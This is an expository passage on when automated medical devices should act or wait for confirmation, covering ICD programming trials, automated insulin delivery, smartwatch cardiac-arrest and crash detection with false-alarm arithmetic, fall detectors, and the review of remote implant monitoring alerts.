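For about two decades, physicians programmed ICDs to act as quickly as possible, typically within three to five seconds. The first recipients had all survived a cardiac arrest, and their doctors feared above all that the device would miss another. Early models didn't store heart traces, so nobody could see how often they treated a harmless rhythm.

MADIT-RIT, which reported in 2012, compared this approach with waiting. Its 1,500 patients had weak hearts but had never had a dangerous ventricular rhythm. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three programmes and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. An independent panel judged each treatment "appropriate" if the rhythm came from the ventricles and "inappropriate" if it did not. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial* gives the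 settings and results:

| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Wait at 170–199 beats a minute | 2.5 s | No treatment | 60 s |
| Wait at 200–249 | 1 s | 2.5 s | 12 s |
| Wait at 250 or more | 1 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Had inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Had appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

The hazard ratio for a first inappropriate treatment was 0.21 in the high-rate group and 0.24 in the delayed group, or between a fifth and a quarter of the rate in the conventional group. For death, the ratio was 0.45 in the high-rate group (confidence interval 0.24 to 0.85) and 0.56 in the delayed group (0.30 to 1.02), which was just short of statistical significance. The ratios for death are based on few deaths, about 34 in the conventional group, 16 in the high-rate group and 21 in the delayed group.

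Most of the inappropriate treatment was pacing. The American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* reports that 104 patients in the conventional group had inappropriate pacing at some point and 31 had an inappropriate shock. The figures were 20 and 14 in the high-rate group, and 25 and 15 in the delayed group. So waiting cut inappropriate shocks by about half and inappropriate pacing by far more.

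Waiting risks letting patients faint before the device acts. The hazard ratios for a first faint were 1.32 with high-rate programming and 1.09 with delayed programming, and neither differed significantly from 1. But their confidence intervals reached 2.47 and 2.05, so the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the risk.

### Why waiting helped

Many of the rhythms that the conventional programme treated would have stopped by themselves. The groups were similar and presumably had similar rhythms, yet 22% of patients in the conventional group received appropriate treatments, compared with 6% in the delayed group. Inappropriate treatments were also less common in the delayed group.

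This changes p in the act-or-check rule. Conventional programming treated 22% of patients for a real ventricular rhythm and 20% for something else. If all of the 22% needed treatment, p was about a half, high enough to favour acting at once in a fast emergency. But treatment counted as "appropriate" whenever the ICD had identified the rhythm correctly, whether or not the patient needed it. If only the 6% whose rhythm outlasted the delay needed treatment, p was closer to one in seven. These estimates are rough, since some patients had both kinds of treatment. The harm of delay was also small in the slower zone, because a heart beating 170 to 199 times a minute usually still pumps some blood.

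The reason for the lower mortality is less clear. Shocks can injure heart muscle, so giving fewer of them may have prevented some deaths. In *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator programming*, Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues (2014) found that patients in the trial who had received inappropriate treatment died at 2.61 times the rate of others, and those who had received appropriate shocks at 6.32 times. But a failing heart produces more dangerous rhythms and is also more likely to kill the patient, so illness could explain some of the link between appropriate shocks and death, and part of the link for inappropriate treatment too.

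The effect of pacing is the main uncertainty. The American College of Cardiology's review suggests that inappropriate pacing may do more harm than cardiologists had assumed, because pacing fell so much more than shocks did. Ruwald and colleagues found no extra deaths among patients who had received only appropriate pacing, with a hazard ratio of 1.02, but the confidence interval of 0.36 to 2.88 is too wide to rule out harm. The result is also little guide to the effect of pacing a rhythm that didn't come from the ventricles. Conventional programming remained linked to twice the death rate of high-rate programming even after the researchers accounted for the treatments patients received. Either the programming did harm that their analysis missed, or chance exaggerated the difference between 34 deaths and 16.

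Later evidence makes it less likely that the whole effect was due to chance. In PROVIDE, a trial with 1,670 patients, longer detection times and higher heart-rate thresholds for treatment reduced deaths by about 30%. De Sensi and colleagues also describe ADVANCE III, in which longer detection reduced treatments by 37% without compromising safety. A pooled analysis of the main studies found half as many inappropriate shocks, fewer deaths and no increase in fainting. However, most participants had never had a dangerous heart rhythm. For people who had survived one, the evidence for longer detection came from only 477 patients in a single trial.

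The benefit of treating a real arrhythmia is also easy to overstate. De Sensi and colleagues discuss VEST, a trial of a wearable defibrillator vest in which 20 patients received appropriate shocks. The shocks initially stopped every recorded arrhythmia, but six of the 20 patients died within 90 days. In two earlier trials, ICDs implanted soon after a heart attack reduced sudden deaths from arrhythmia but not deaths overall. A shock can correct the rhythm of a heart that is too damaged to keep the patient alive, so the harm of missing an arrhythmia is sometimes less than the loss of a whole life.

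### Guidelines and factory settings

Stuart, in *AHA*, quotes an editorial on MADIT-RIT in which the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff told physicians to favour "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". Wilkoff accepted that ICDs would then miss some important arrhythmias, in exchange for less harm and better survival overall.

The heart rhythm societies adopted a milder version, without the trial's 60-second wait. *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2019) gives their current settings. For patients with no history of ventricular tachycardia, most makers' devices should have a treatment threshold of about 185 to 188 beats a minute and wait 30 beats, or roughly ten seconds, before treating. Boston Scientific's devices, which measure the wait in seconds, can be set to treat either from 185 beats a minute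 after about 12 seconds or from 200 after about 2.5. If the patient has had tachycardia before, treatment should start 10 to 20 beats a minute below its known rate.

Some patients have come to harm with the recommended settings. Stiles and colleagues warn that this can happen with Abbott's devices when a tachycardia wavers across the boundary between two zones, because the device may split the beats between two counts and take twice as long to detect it. They also point out that patients never learn when the settings have spared them a needless shock, while a failure to treat leaves a detailed record. Physicians who learn mainly from individual cases will therefore tend to shorten the wait before treatment too much, so Stiles and colleagues give more weight to randomised trials and large registries.

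In practice, the manufacturer often chooses the settings. Perrotta, Calò and colleagues (2026), in *Adherence to consensus-based implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming and impact on therapy delivery*, examined the settings of 4,021 Italian patients with Boston Scientific devices. Before 2020, only 0.3% of the devices met all the criteria for high-rate programming. The company changed its factory settings in June 2020, and by 2023, 15% did. Physicians rarely revisited the settings, and the number of devices that met the criteria went only from 179 at the first check to 183 at the last. Almost none of the devices used the full delayed programme.

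Devices with high-rate settings delivered pacing or shocks at about half the rate of the others. Perrotta and colleagues, two of whom work for Boston Scientific, had no information on fainting, deaths or why physicians chose their settings, so some of the 85% may have had good reasons to differ. But the settings changed with the factory defaults and barely changed afterward, which suggests that many physicians were not deciding separately for each patient. *Real World Performance of an Individualized Antitachycardia Pacing Algorithm*, a 2025 study of patients whose tachycardia an ICD had recorded, found a similar reliance on defaults. In the slower treatment zone, 48% of patients had the factory wait of 16 beats, while the rest had waits of 12 to 100 beats.

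### When the patient can hold off a shock

A defibrillator worn as a vest sounds an alarm before it delivers a shock, and a conscious wearer can press buttons to prevent the shock. In a European registry of 781 wearers that De Sensi and colleagues describe, 22 people prevented 47 shocks this way. In 23 cases the rhythm came from the upper chambers of the heart, so a shock would have been inappropriate. The other 24 were sustained ventricular tachycardias in 12 patients who were well enough to press the buttons. Ten other patients needed and received shocks, all of which worked.

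The buttons test whether enough blood is reaching the brain for the patient to react, which heart rate measures only indirectly. But the registry doesn't show what would have happened to the 12 patients without the veto. A patient can also be awake during a tachycardia that later turns into fibrillation, so the device must keep monitoring after a veto and be ready to treat if the patient gets worse.

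*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposed in 2023 to give people with implants a similar choice through a phone app. Modern programming has already reduced the share of patients who receive an inappropriate shock within four years to 7%, so there is less room for improvement than in 2012. The app would also need a phone within reach and a working connection, and it could not distinguish a patient who had collapsed from one who was awake but had left the phone in another room.

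A longer warning would make a check easier. Antoun and colleagues describe software that used heart-rhythm data from 788 ICD patients to predict appropriate shocks. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale as the apnoea software, it scored 0.87 ten seconds before the arrhythmia and 0.81 five minutes before. Five minutes is enough time for a patient to pull over while driving or answer a question.

Useful warnings are very hard to achieve because shocks are rare. If 5% of patients need a shock each year, there is one shock for every 20 patient-years, which contain about 2.1 million five-minute periods. Software that checked each period, caught every arrhythmia and had a specificity of 99.9% would still give about 2,100 false warnings for each real one. Patients might tolerate that rate if each warning only triggered something harmless, such as gently slowing the heart, but they would not tolerate having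 to answer a question each time.

### Automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin delivery system adjusts its treatment every few minutes, day and night, whereas an ICD may go years without treating its user. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, software calculates a dose, and a pump delivers insulin through a small tube. Most users have type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes almost no insulin. Too little insulin lets glucose rise and can lead within hours to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, while too much makes glucose dangerously low.

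Control-IQ, the software in insulin pumps from Tandem Diabetes Care, takes a sensor reading every five minutes and predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. In its standard mode, it leaves the background flow of insulin alone if the prediction is between 112.5 and 160 mg/dL. It increases the flow if the prediction is above that range, reduces it if the prediction is below, and stops insulin altogether if the prediction is under 70. If the prediction is above 180, it can also give an extra dose, but at most once an hour and only 60% of the calculated amount.

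The caution about extra doses makes sense because a dose keeps working for several hours. A pump that stopped because of a wrong prediction can start again at the next reading, so a brief pause does little harm and the software can make it on a forecast alone. With an ICD, by contrast, failing to act is usually the more dangerous mistake once the heart has stopped pumping.

The system adjusts background insulin automatically, but the user still makes several decisions. Food can raise glucose faster than injected insulin lowers it, so users normally enter the amount of carbohydrate before eating. With the Bionic Pancreas, they enter only whether the meal is usual, larger or smaller for that time of day. Users can set a higher glucose target before exercise, and they have to replace the tubing and respond to alarms. When glucose is already low, stopping the pump works too slowly, so the person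 has to eat sugar.

Randomised trials support automating insulin delivery. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues compared Control-IQ with an ordinary pump and glucose sensor in 168 people (*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, 2019). The share of time that users' glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% without it. The difference is about two and a half hours a day. Because both groups had a pump and a sensor, the automation is the most likely reason for the improvement.

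*A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025) followed 319 people with type 2 diabetes who used insulin. It tracked HbA1c, a measure of glucose over the previous two to three months. After 13 weeks, average HbA1c had fallen from 8.2% to 7.3% in the group using automated insulin delivery, and from 8.1% to 7.7% in the group using their usual insulin treatment and a glucose sensor.

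These trials measured glucose well but were too small and short to establish the effect on rare emergencies. In the 2022 trial, the Bionic Pancreas improved HbA1c, but severe low glucose occurred 17.7 times per 100 person-years with the device and 10.8 times with usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. Even so, better average glucose does not show that a system prevents severe lows.

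### When the sensor or pump fails

A closed loop needs something safe to do when it loses its readings. If Control-IQ, which automates insulin delivery on a pump, receives no glucose readings for about 20 minutes, it returns to the background rate that the user and clinician programmed, and the user goes back to checking and correcting glucose by hand. That rate may not suit the moment, but it is a reasonable fallback because it is close to what an ordinary pump would deliver.

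An ICD has no comparable intermediate option. A broken lead can produce electrical noise that resembles a very fast heartbeat, and the device may then shock a conscious patient repeatedly. Some ICDs compare the signal with a second recording from the electrodes that deliver the shock, and withhold treatment if the fast beats appear on only one. This can make the device withhold a shock during real fibrillation, though that is extremely rare. Other software alerts a clinic or the patient to early signs of lead failure, but it produces many false alarms.

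A wrong reading is harder to handle than a missing one. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could give falsely low readings. The company had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected to the fault. Many of the users in these reports dosed by hand, so the figures don't measure failures of automation. But some automated pumps use the Libre 3 Plus, and a falsely low reading would make such a pump deliver less insulin than the person needed. The pump would respond straight away, while a person who felt well could question the reading and check it with a finger prick.

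Pumps can also stop. In August 2025, Tandem issued a correction for some of its t:slim X2 pumps because a wiring fault in the speaker could trigger a malfunction that halted insulin delivery. The company had confirmed 700 adverse events, including 59 injuries. Stopping is a sensible response to many machine faults, but for someone who makes no insulin it is safe only if they notice and switch to injections, which they are least likely to do while asleep.

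The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses these problems in its 2023 guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*. The FDA advises makers to design fallback modes for faults such as an unreliable sensor, and to test the controller against differences between patients' bodies. It also advises them to check that users understand what the device is doing and can take over. The guidance is not binding, but a separate regulation for software that controls insulin pumps requires, among other things, evidence that treatment stays safe when devices lose their connection and when they reconnect.

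Automatic treatment for opioid overdose is at a much earlier stage. The drug naloxone can restore breathing, but a person who has overdosed alone can't take it. Researchers at the University of Washington built a wearable injector that detects when breathing stops, and they reported in 2021 that it gave naloxone to healthy volunteers who held their breath. Another group has tested an implant in pigs. Neither experiment shows how often such a device would inject someone who was just sleeping or sitting still, or whether it would save people who use opioids at home.

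## Watches and home sensors that call for help

An ICD or an insulin pump delivers treatment itself, while a watch or a home sensor can only call for help. A needless phone call does far less harm than a needless shock, so these devices can act on weaker evidence. But a warranted call helps only if somebody answers, takes it seriously and arrives in time.

### Building a detector without cardiac arrests

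Google's three-stage loss-of-pulse detection relies partly on a machine-learning model, and its developers had very few real cardiac arrests to train it on. Shah and Sunshine estimate that recording a few hundred arrests as they happened would take millions of person-years of wear. They instead studied patients already scheduled for a test of an implanted defibrillator. During the test, the patient's heart goes into ventricular fibrillation, and the implant shocks it back to a normal rhythm. The patients wore a watch so the researchers could record the wrist signal when the heart stopped pumping.

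To study more people, the researchers used a pneumatic tourniquet, a cuff that cuts off the blood supply to the arm. This was safer and easier to repeat, and the signal at the wrist looked similar, with no significant difference in strength at normal pulse frequencies. According to Google's *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025), the feature's instructions for use, the data set included 99 people with a tourniquet and more than 100,000 hours of ordinary life from hundreds of people whose pulse never stopped. The developers trained the model on data from some of these people, froze it, and tested it on data from others.

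The finished detector misses about one simulated arrest in three. HospiMedica's *Smartwatch Algorithm Detects Cardiac Arrest* gives the 2025 *Nature* paper's sensitivity figure as 67.23%. Google's instructions report 69.3% across 135 users, or 64.5% after adjusting for how the watch performed when people pretended to collapse.

That result would be poor for a hospital monitor, but Google is comparing the watch with nobody noticing the arrest. According to Shah and Sunshine, between half and three-quarters of out-of-hospital arrests are unwitnessed, and in about half of those the patient is found too late and gets no resuscitation. The feature is already available in 16 countries, but Thornber argues in *Google's AI Smartwatch Detects Cardiac Arrest with High Accuracy* that it needs better sensitivity and fewer false positives before widespread use. Improving both at once is hard because each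 of the three stages that screen out false alarms can also screen out a real arrest.

Real arrests may be harder to detect than simulated ones. A tourniquet cuts off the pulse abruptly, and the watch's first stage is designed to detect an abrupt loss of pulse. Van den Beuken and colleagues point out that in a significant share of real arrests the circulation fails gradually, as it did in the dying man they recorded. Their algorithm detected his arrest, but it works differently from Google's. Google's sensitivity figures all come from simulations, so its sensitivity for people who collapse at home could be noticeably lower.

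### From one errant call to a million wearers

Google's rate of one errant call per 21.67 person-years comes from hundreds of people who wore the watch during everyday life. At that rate, a million people who wore the watch constantly would generate about 46,000 errant calls a year.

PulsePoint's *Alachua County's bystander CPR rates save lives, study finds* (2026) cites an American Heart Association figure of more than 350,000 out-of-hospital cardiac arrests a year in the United States. In a population of about 340 million, that rate would mean about 1,030 arrests a year among the same million wearers. If half to three-quarters of these are unwitnessed and the watch detects 67% of those, it would call for help for about 350 to 520 people a year. At the middle of that range, 430, there would be about 107 false calls for each real one.

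The ratio for actual users could be worse, since Google excludes people with known heart disease, who have many of the arrests. It also excludes people under 22, who have few, and this tends to improve the ratio.

A much bigger problem is that the false-call rate rests on a single call. If errant calls happen independently and at a steady rate, then one call in 21.67 years is compatible with a true rate 40 times lower or five and a half times higher (a standard 95% interval). For a million wearers with 430 real detections:

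| | Errant calls a year | Chance that a call is real |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 1,200 | 27% |
| Best estimate | 46,000 | 0.9% |
| Upper limit | 257,000 | 0.2% |

Under the act-or-check rule, with the invented numbers for a fast event, acting at once was better when more than 5.1% of alerts were real. The best estimate here is well below that threshold, and the lower limit is well above it. An ambulance service therefore can't use Google's studies to decide whether to send a crew to every such call or check first.

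Google's instructions also give a higher rate of false calls, one in 7.75 user-years, based on 131 people in one study. At that rate, a million users would generate 129,000 false calls a year. Both rates may well be based on the same call, divided here by a shorter period, in which case the choice of studies changes the rate almost threefold. The instructions also give the share of days without a false call as 99.965%, but with a confidence interval of 99.980% to 99.999%, which doesn't contain that figure. The interval is probably the mistake, because one call in 7.75 years does work out at 99.965%.

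Better numbers should be easy to get, because Google collects data on how people use the feature and on each detected loss of pulse. If Google published the number of calls per year of wear, readers could tell whether the rate is closer to 1,600 or 257,000 calls per million wearers, even if nobody followed up on the calls.

### What the 35 seconds are worth

False check-ins can happen when people fall asleep on an arm and squeeze its blood supply, or take the watch off while its sensor still registers a wrist. Before prompting the wearer, the watch runs background checks for up to 20 seconds, including one for whether it is on a wrist. The wearer usually doesn't notice them.

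Wearers in the study cleared 15 of 16 check-in prompts, so without the prompts there would presumably have been 16 calls instead of one. If the same ratio held for a million wearers, removing the prompts would raise mistaken calls from 46,000 to about 740,000 a year. But with only 16 cases, the true share of prompts that wearers clear could be anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%.

The veto looks well worth having, even though the 35-second countdown reduces a patient's chance of survival by about 4 to 6% in relative terms. If one life is saved for every six detections, which is Shah and Sunshine's optimistic figure, 430 detections would save about 70 people a year, and the countdown would lead to the deaths of three or four of them. It would also prevent nearly 700,000 calls, or around 200,000 for each life lost. At two minutes a call, answering 200,000 calls would take one dispatcher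 more than three years of full-time work, while other callers waited.

The response window may not need to last 35 seconds. Twenty seconds would work nearly as well if most wearers respond to the first prompt, but much worse if many notice only the second, louder one.

A veto can also stop a real call. Any arm movement dismisses the first prompt, so a relative who found the wearer and shook them might dismiss it by accident. This error is fairly harmless because the relative can then phone for help, but a twitch of a dying person's arm would matter if no one else were there.

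Even with the veto, there would be about 660 false calls for each life saved. If a dispatcher could settle each one in two minutes, they would take 22 hours in total, a small amount of work for a life saved. If an ambulance went to all of them and each trip took an hour, crews would lose 660 hours. The case for the watch therefore depends heavily on whether dispatchers can settle false calls without sending an ambulance.

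### Falls and crashes

Apple and Google watches can call for help after a hard fall (KBY Technologies, *Fall detection and Emergency SOS on Apple Watch and Google Pixel Watch*, 2026). Wearable fall detectors mostly use motion sensors to detect a rapid change of orientation followed by a hard impact. Apple's crash detection, introduced with the iPhone 14 in 2022, combines motion, location and microphone data. According to Apple, the watch sounds an alarm and taps the wrist during a countdown. If the wearer doesn't respond, it calls the emergency services and plays a recorded message with the coordinates and a search radius. It also messages the wearer's emergency contacts.

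Within weeks, skiers' devices were calling for help without the skiers knowing. MacRumors (2022) reported that the emergency call centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automated crash notifications from four ski areas in one weekend, or one every 13 or 14 minutes if they arrived during eight hours of skiing a day. According to Digital Trends, none involved an emergency. The Colorado Sun found that Pitkin County, also in Colorado, received 15 to 20 a day. Digital Trends also reported that in Japan, emergency services in a resort area of Nagano counted 134 false calls in 39 days, mainly from crash detection, and a skiing area in Gifu counted 135 in 23 days.

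Dummer, whose team answers Summit County's emergency calls, told The Colorado Sun, "We are absolutely diverting essential resources away from people who need it". Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* notes that a small ski town may have only one dispatcher on duty. A false-call rate that looks tolerable nationally can overwhelm a centre with one dispatcher, because the calls come from the same slopes on the same afternoons.

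Not every dispatcher objected. Suzie Butterfield, a dispatch supervisor in a different Summit County, in Utah, told KPCW (2022) that her centre got three to five of these alerts a day early in the season and 20 to 25 at busy times. Most were minor, but when someone was badly hurt, the alert let her connect them with ski patrol.

Apple acknowledged that the feature had called emergency services when nobody had had a severe crash or fall. MacRumors (2023) reports that the company changed the software late in 2022 and sent four people to watch Dummer's team for a day, but that it was unclear whether this had reduced false calls. These counts come from the feature's first winter, so they are a poor guide to how often it makes false calls now.

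Apple also pointed to the lives it had saved. Advisory Board (2023) mentions a driver who hit a telephone pole in Indianapolis and a man who fell off a cliff while hiking in New Jersey. *Apple Watch SOS Feature Helps Save A Man Who Was Knocked Unconscious* (Heisler, 2026) describes how a watch helped rescuers reach a badly injured mountain biker. These rescues show that the calls are sometimes vital. But neither the rescues nor the complaints show how many needless calls are made for each rescue, because nobody reporting them counted both.

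The skiers also show how a wearer's veto can fail. Fox Business describes a 10-second delay followed by a 10-second countdown with loud whoops, but Butterfield said that most people didn't realise they had called. An alarm from a phone under a ski jacket is easy to miss. If the wearer never noticed the alarm, their failure to cancel the call isn't evidence that they are unconscious. A longer countdown wouldn't help much, but a stronger buzz on the wrist might.

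### How often fall detectors are right

*The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a 2026 review, describes wearable fall detectors that reached 95% or even 100% accuracy in laboratory tests, but most of the tests used healthy volunteers who fell on purpose. Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices*, note that performance drops in real use and that watches and phones detect soft falls poorly. When an older person slides down a wall, the sensor records no hard impact, but the person may need help just as much as someone who falls hard.

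In ordinary life, wearables detect 81.9% of falls with a specificity of 62.5%, according to *Real-World Accuracy of Wearable Activity Trackers for Detecting Medical Conditions*, a 2024 meta-analysis. The specificity is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a harmless case. *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* (2021) gives more usable numbers. In that study, 23 people at high risk of falling carried a phone for a total of 2,070 days. The phone detected 27 of their 37 falls and raised a false alarm every 46 days on average, so 37.5% of its alerts were for actual falls. About two-fifths of the false alarms were stumbles, which a doctor might still want to know about.

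The phone gave false alarms about 170 times as often as the watch's loss-of-pulse detector called for help by mistake, but the phone's alerts were about 40 times as likely to be real because falls were much more common than cardiac arrests. The phone's users fell about once every eight weeks, while about one person in a thousand has a cardiac arrest each year.

With a camera or radar sensor in the room, the person doesn't need to wear a device. *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* (2026) tested an AI camera system with care facility residents who had Parkinson's disease or similar conditions. Recordings from 267 days of observation contained 74 falls within view. The system identified 39 of them, and the facility's usual reporting identified 21.

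Every fall that staff reported was real, compared with 45.3% of the camera system's alerts. The system raised about one false alert every six days, a small burden in a building with staff on hand, given that nearly twice as many falls were detected. After the researchers updated the software part-way through, the share of falls it caught rose from 40% to 68%, while the share of its alerts that were real fell from 52% to 42%. With so few falls, chance could account for part of the change, but a more sensitive detector usually does raise more false alarms.

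### Alarms that go to an operator first

Many older people have a button, often on a pendant, that they can press when they need help. The alarm goes to an operator at a monitoring centre instead of the emergency services. Some of these devices also detect falls.

Janovský, Maška and Hána (2024), in *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses*, studied two years of alarms from 216 clients of a Czech service. Their average age was 84, and each carried a tracker with an SOS button and automatic fall detection. The 4,409 alarms break down as follows:

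| Outcome | Alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Needed action from the centre | 732 | 16.6% |
| Accidental | 2,438 | 55.3% |
| Test | 508 | 11.5% |
| Other | 731 | 16.6% |

Only 300 alarms came from the fall detector. Even if all of them were accidental, people must have pressed the button by mistake more than 2,100 times, over half of all button presses. Leaving detection to a person therefore does not prevent false alarms. These clients each had between five and six accidental alarms per year, over 100 times the best estimate for mistaken calls from Google's watch.

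With that many accidental alarms, sending an ambulance to every one makes little sense. An operator can usually identify the accidents by talking to the client, because someone who has pressed a button was conscious a moment ago and can probably explain what happened. Most of the problems can also wait a few minutes. Under the earlier rule, a slow event was worth checking first unless more than 75% of alerts were real, and here about 17% needed action.

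A person in cardiac arrest can't press a button or answer a question. An operator who phones and gets no answer therefore learns little more than the watch's two unanswered prompts had already shown, and the call delays help by another minute or so. It makes sense, then, for a loss-of-pulse call to go straight to the emergency services and for a pendant alarm to go to an operator first, even though both devices produce mostly false alarms. Fall detectors are an intermediate case, because the wearer may be unconscious or may just be embarrassed and able to say so.

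### After the call connects

Once the call goes through, the dispatcher decides what to send. If the wearer wakes up or a neighbour comes in, either can tap a button to stop the recorded message and talk to the dispatcher. But only the dispatcher hears the message, so a bystander who doesn't look at the watch may not realise a call is under way. Google tells people who call by mistake to stay on the line and explain, so the dispatcher is the last check against a false alarm.

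Dispatchers differ widely in how they use their discretion. *Underutilized Potential of a Nationwide Community First Responder System* (Shahriari, Kjærulf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in the Copenhagen area that can send volunteers to a nearby cardiac arrest, but only if a call-taker activates it by hand. Sciencenews.dk's *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders* reports that call-takers vary in whether they do so, and quotes the cardiologist Fredrik Folke, who was surprised that they didn't use the system more often. Any time a watch saves before the call can be lost at this step.

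Faster alerts don't necessarily change the care a patient receives. PulsePoint Respond is an app that notifies nearby volunteers of a suspected cardiac arrest in a public place and shows them where to find a defibrillator. ICT&health's *CPR alert app fails to improve emergency response in trial* (2026) describes a randomised trial in British Columbia and Columbus, Ohio. Between June 2021 and March 2026, researchers assigned 17,547 emergency calls to normal dispatch with or without the app. The main analysis covered 355 confirmed arrests, 178 of them with volunteer alerts. The alerts did not significantly increase cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) or defibrillator use by bystanders.

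The trial had only about 178 patients in each group, so the app would have had to raise the rate of bystander CPR by around ten percentage points for the result to be significant. A smaller benefit could have gone unnoticed. The trial is still better evidence than the Florida study that PulsePoint promotes, in which bystander CPR became more common after a county adopted the app. Other changes in the county over the same years, such as more residents learning CPR, could have contributed to that increase.

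HeartRunner, a larger Danish trial that analysed 2,060 suspected arrests, did find that alerting volunteers changed what bystanders did (European Society of Cardiology, 2026). Where volunteers were three to nine minutes away, alerts raised bystander CPR from 75% to 86% and defibrillation from 6% to 14%. But 30-day survival did not differ significantly in this group, at 13% with alerts and 14% without, or where volunteers were closer, at 15% with alerts and 17% without.

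One explanation for the North American result is that bystanders there already gave CPR fairly often, which left little room for improvement. But HeartRunner found a clear increase from 75%, so trial size may matter as much. For HeartRunner, Folke points to ambulances arriving in about seven minutes, which left volunteers little time to make a difference. Volunteers might achieve more in rural areas where ambulances take longer, but nobody has yet tested that in a comparable trial.

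In both trials, someone had already called for help. A watch is for people whose collapse might otherwise go unnoticed for hours, so it could save far more time than an app that brings a volunteer a few minutes early. But it can't start CPR. Detection takes up to a minute and the countdown another 35 seconds, so even if an ambulance arrived seven minutes later, the patient would wait about eight and a half minutes for the first chest compression. If the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10% a minute, 60 to 85% of it would be lost by then.

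Volunteers could fill part of that gap if dispatchers alerted them to calls from watches. But PulsePoint's alerts in the trial covered only public places, and people who collapse alone are often at home behind a locked door.

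## Monitoring centres where people read the alerts

Many heart problems develop over days, which leaves time for a person to read an alert before anyone responds. Staff at clinics for people with heart implants read these alerts every working day. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) treats dangerous rhythms automatically, but it also sends reports on its battery, its leads and the patient's heart, and someone has to decide which reports need a response.

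### What arrives and who reads it

A bedside transmitter or a phone app collects data from the implant and sends it to the manufacturer's server, where clinic staff log in to read it. Some transmissions are scheduled check-ups, some are alerts that the implant sends when a reading crosses a set limit, and some come from patients who have felt unwell. Even implants with a continuous connection often transmit only once a day, so an alert may be hours old when it reaches the clinic. The main international guidance for this monitoring is the *2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement on practical management* (Ferrick, Raj and colleagues, 2023), from four heart rhythm societies.

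Ferrick and colleagues divide important alerts into two levels. A red alert means that the implant may no longer be able to treat the patient, for example because its battery is nearly flat or a lead has broken. More than two shocks also count as red, since the patient may be getting worse or the shocks may not be working. A yellow alert, such as one for a slow rise in the energy needed to pace the heart, deserves an early look but can usually wait. Calvanese, D'Amore and colleagues (2026) write in *Integrating remote CIED monitoring into heart failure care* that staff usually call the patient in quickly for repeated shocks or a suspected broken lead. For lesser problems, they bring forward an appointment or check the data more often.

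A nurse or technician normally reads the data first. The Japanese Heart Rhythm Society's *Expert Consensus Statement* (Watanabe, Nishii and colleagues, 2026) lets nurses and clinical engineers analyse alerts and contact patients under procedures agreed with a physician. Physicians make the treatment decisions.

Giannola, Torcivia and colleagues (2019) describe a stricter division of labour at a hospital in Sicily in *Outsourcing the Remote Management of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*. For eight months, an outside centre with one nurse and one supporting physician read the transmissions of 153 patients every working day. The centre took no action on "green" transmissions, which contained nothing on an agreed list of problems. It had to email the hospital about "amber" ones within two working days, and both phone and email about "red" ones within one working day. The hospital's clinicians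 decided what to do for the patient.

| Colour | Transmissions | Share | Led to a visit or hospital stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 551 | 84.3% | Not passed on |
| Amber | 88 | 13.5% | 7 |
| Red | 15 | 2.3% | 9 |

The centre read about 41 transmissions for each one that led to a visit or a hospital stay. In 70 of the 88 amber cases, the hospital had already dealt with the problem and simply kept watching it.

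Before the project, three physicians read transmissions between other work. The median wait was 11 days, and 21% of transmissions were still unread after a month. With the outside centre, the median fell to less than 24 hours. The project only compared one period with the next, and it helped to validate a commercial service from the implant maker Medtronic, but a drop that large is unlikely to be chance. A nurse on the hospital's own staff with the same daily duty might have done as well as the outside centre. Giannola and colleagues also judged safety by how quickly the centre worked, which doesn't show whether the centre wrongly dismissed any of the 551 green transmissions.

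### The hours when nobody is reading

Ferrick and colleagues consider it reasonable for clinics to review and respond to high-priority alerts within one business day. This rests on expert opinion, because nobody has compared patient outcomes across different response times or studied whether answering alerts at night and at weekends helps. Watanabe and colleagues allow two days, not counting days when the clinic is closed. Ahmad, Straw and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising remote monitoring for cardiac implantable electronic devices*, surveyed 115 British specialists and recommend a seven-day service that deals with alerts within 24 hours, though support for working seven days was only moderate.

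A clinic that opens from nine to five on weekdays is closed for 128 of the week's 168 hours. If alerts arrive evenly through the week, about three-quarters arrive while the clinic is closed, and the average alert waits 15 hours for it to open. Weekends cause most of that delay. Opening for the same hours on Saturday and Sunday would cut the average to about five hours. A clinic can meet the one-business-day standard even if an alert that arrives on Friday evening waits until Monday afternoon, nearly three days later.

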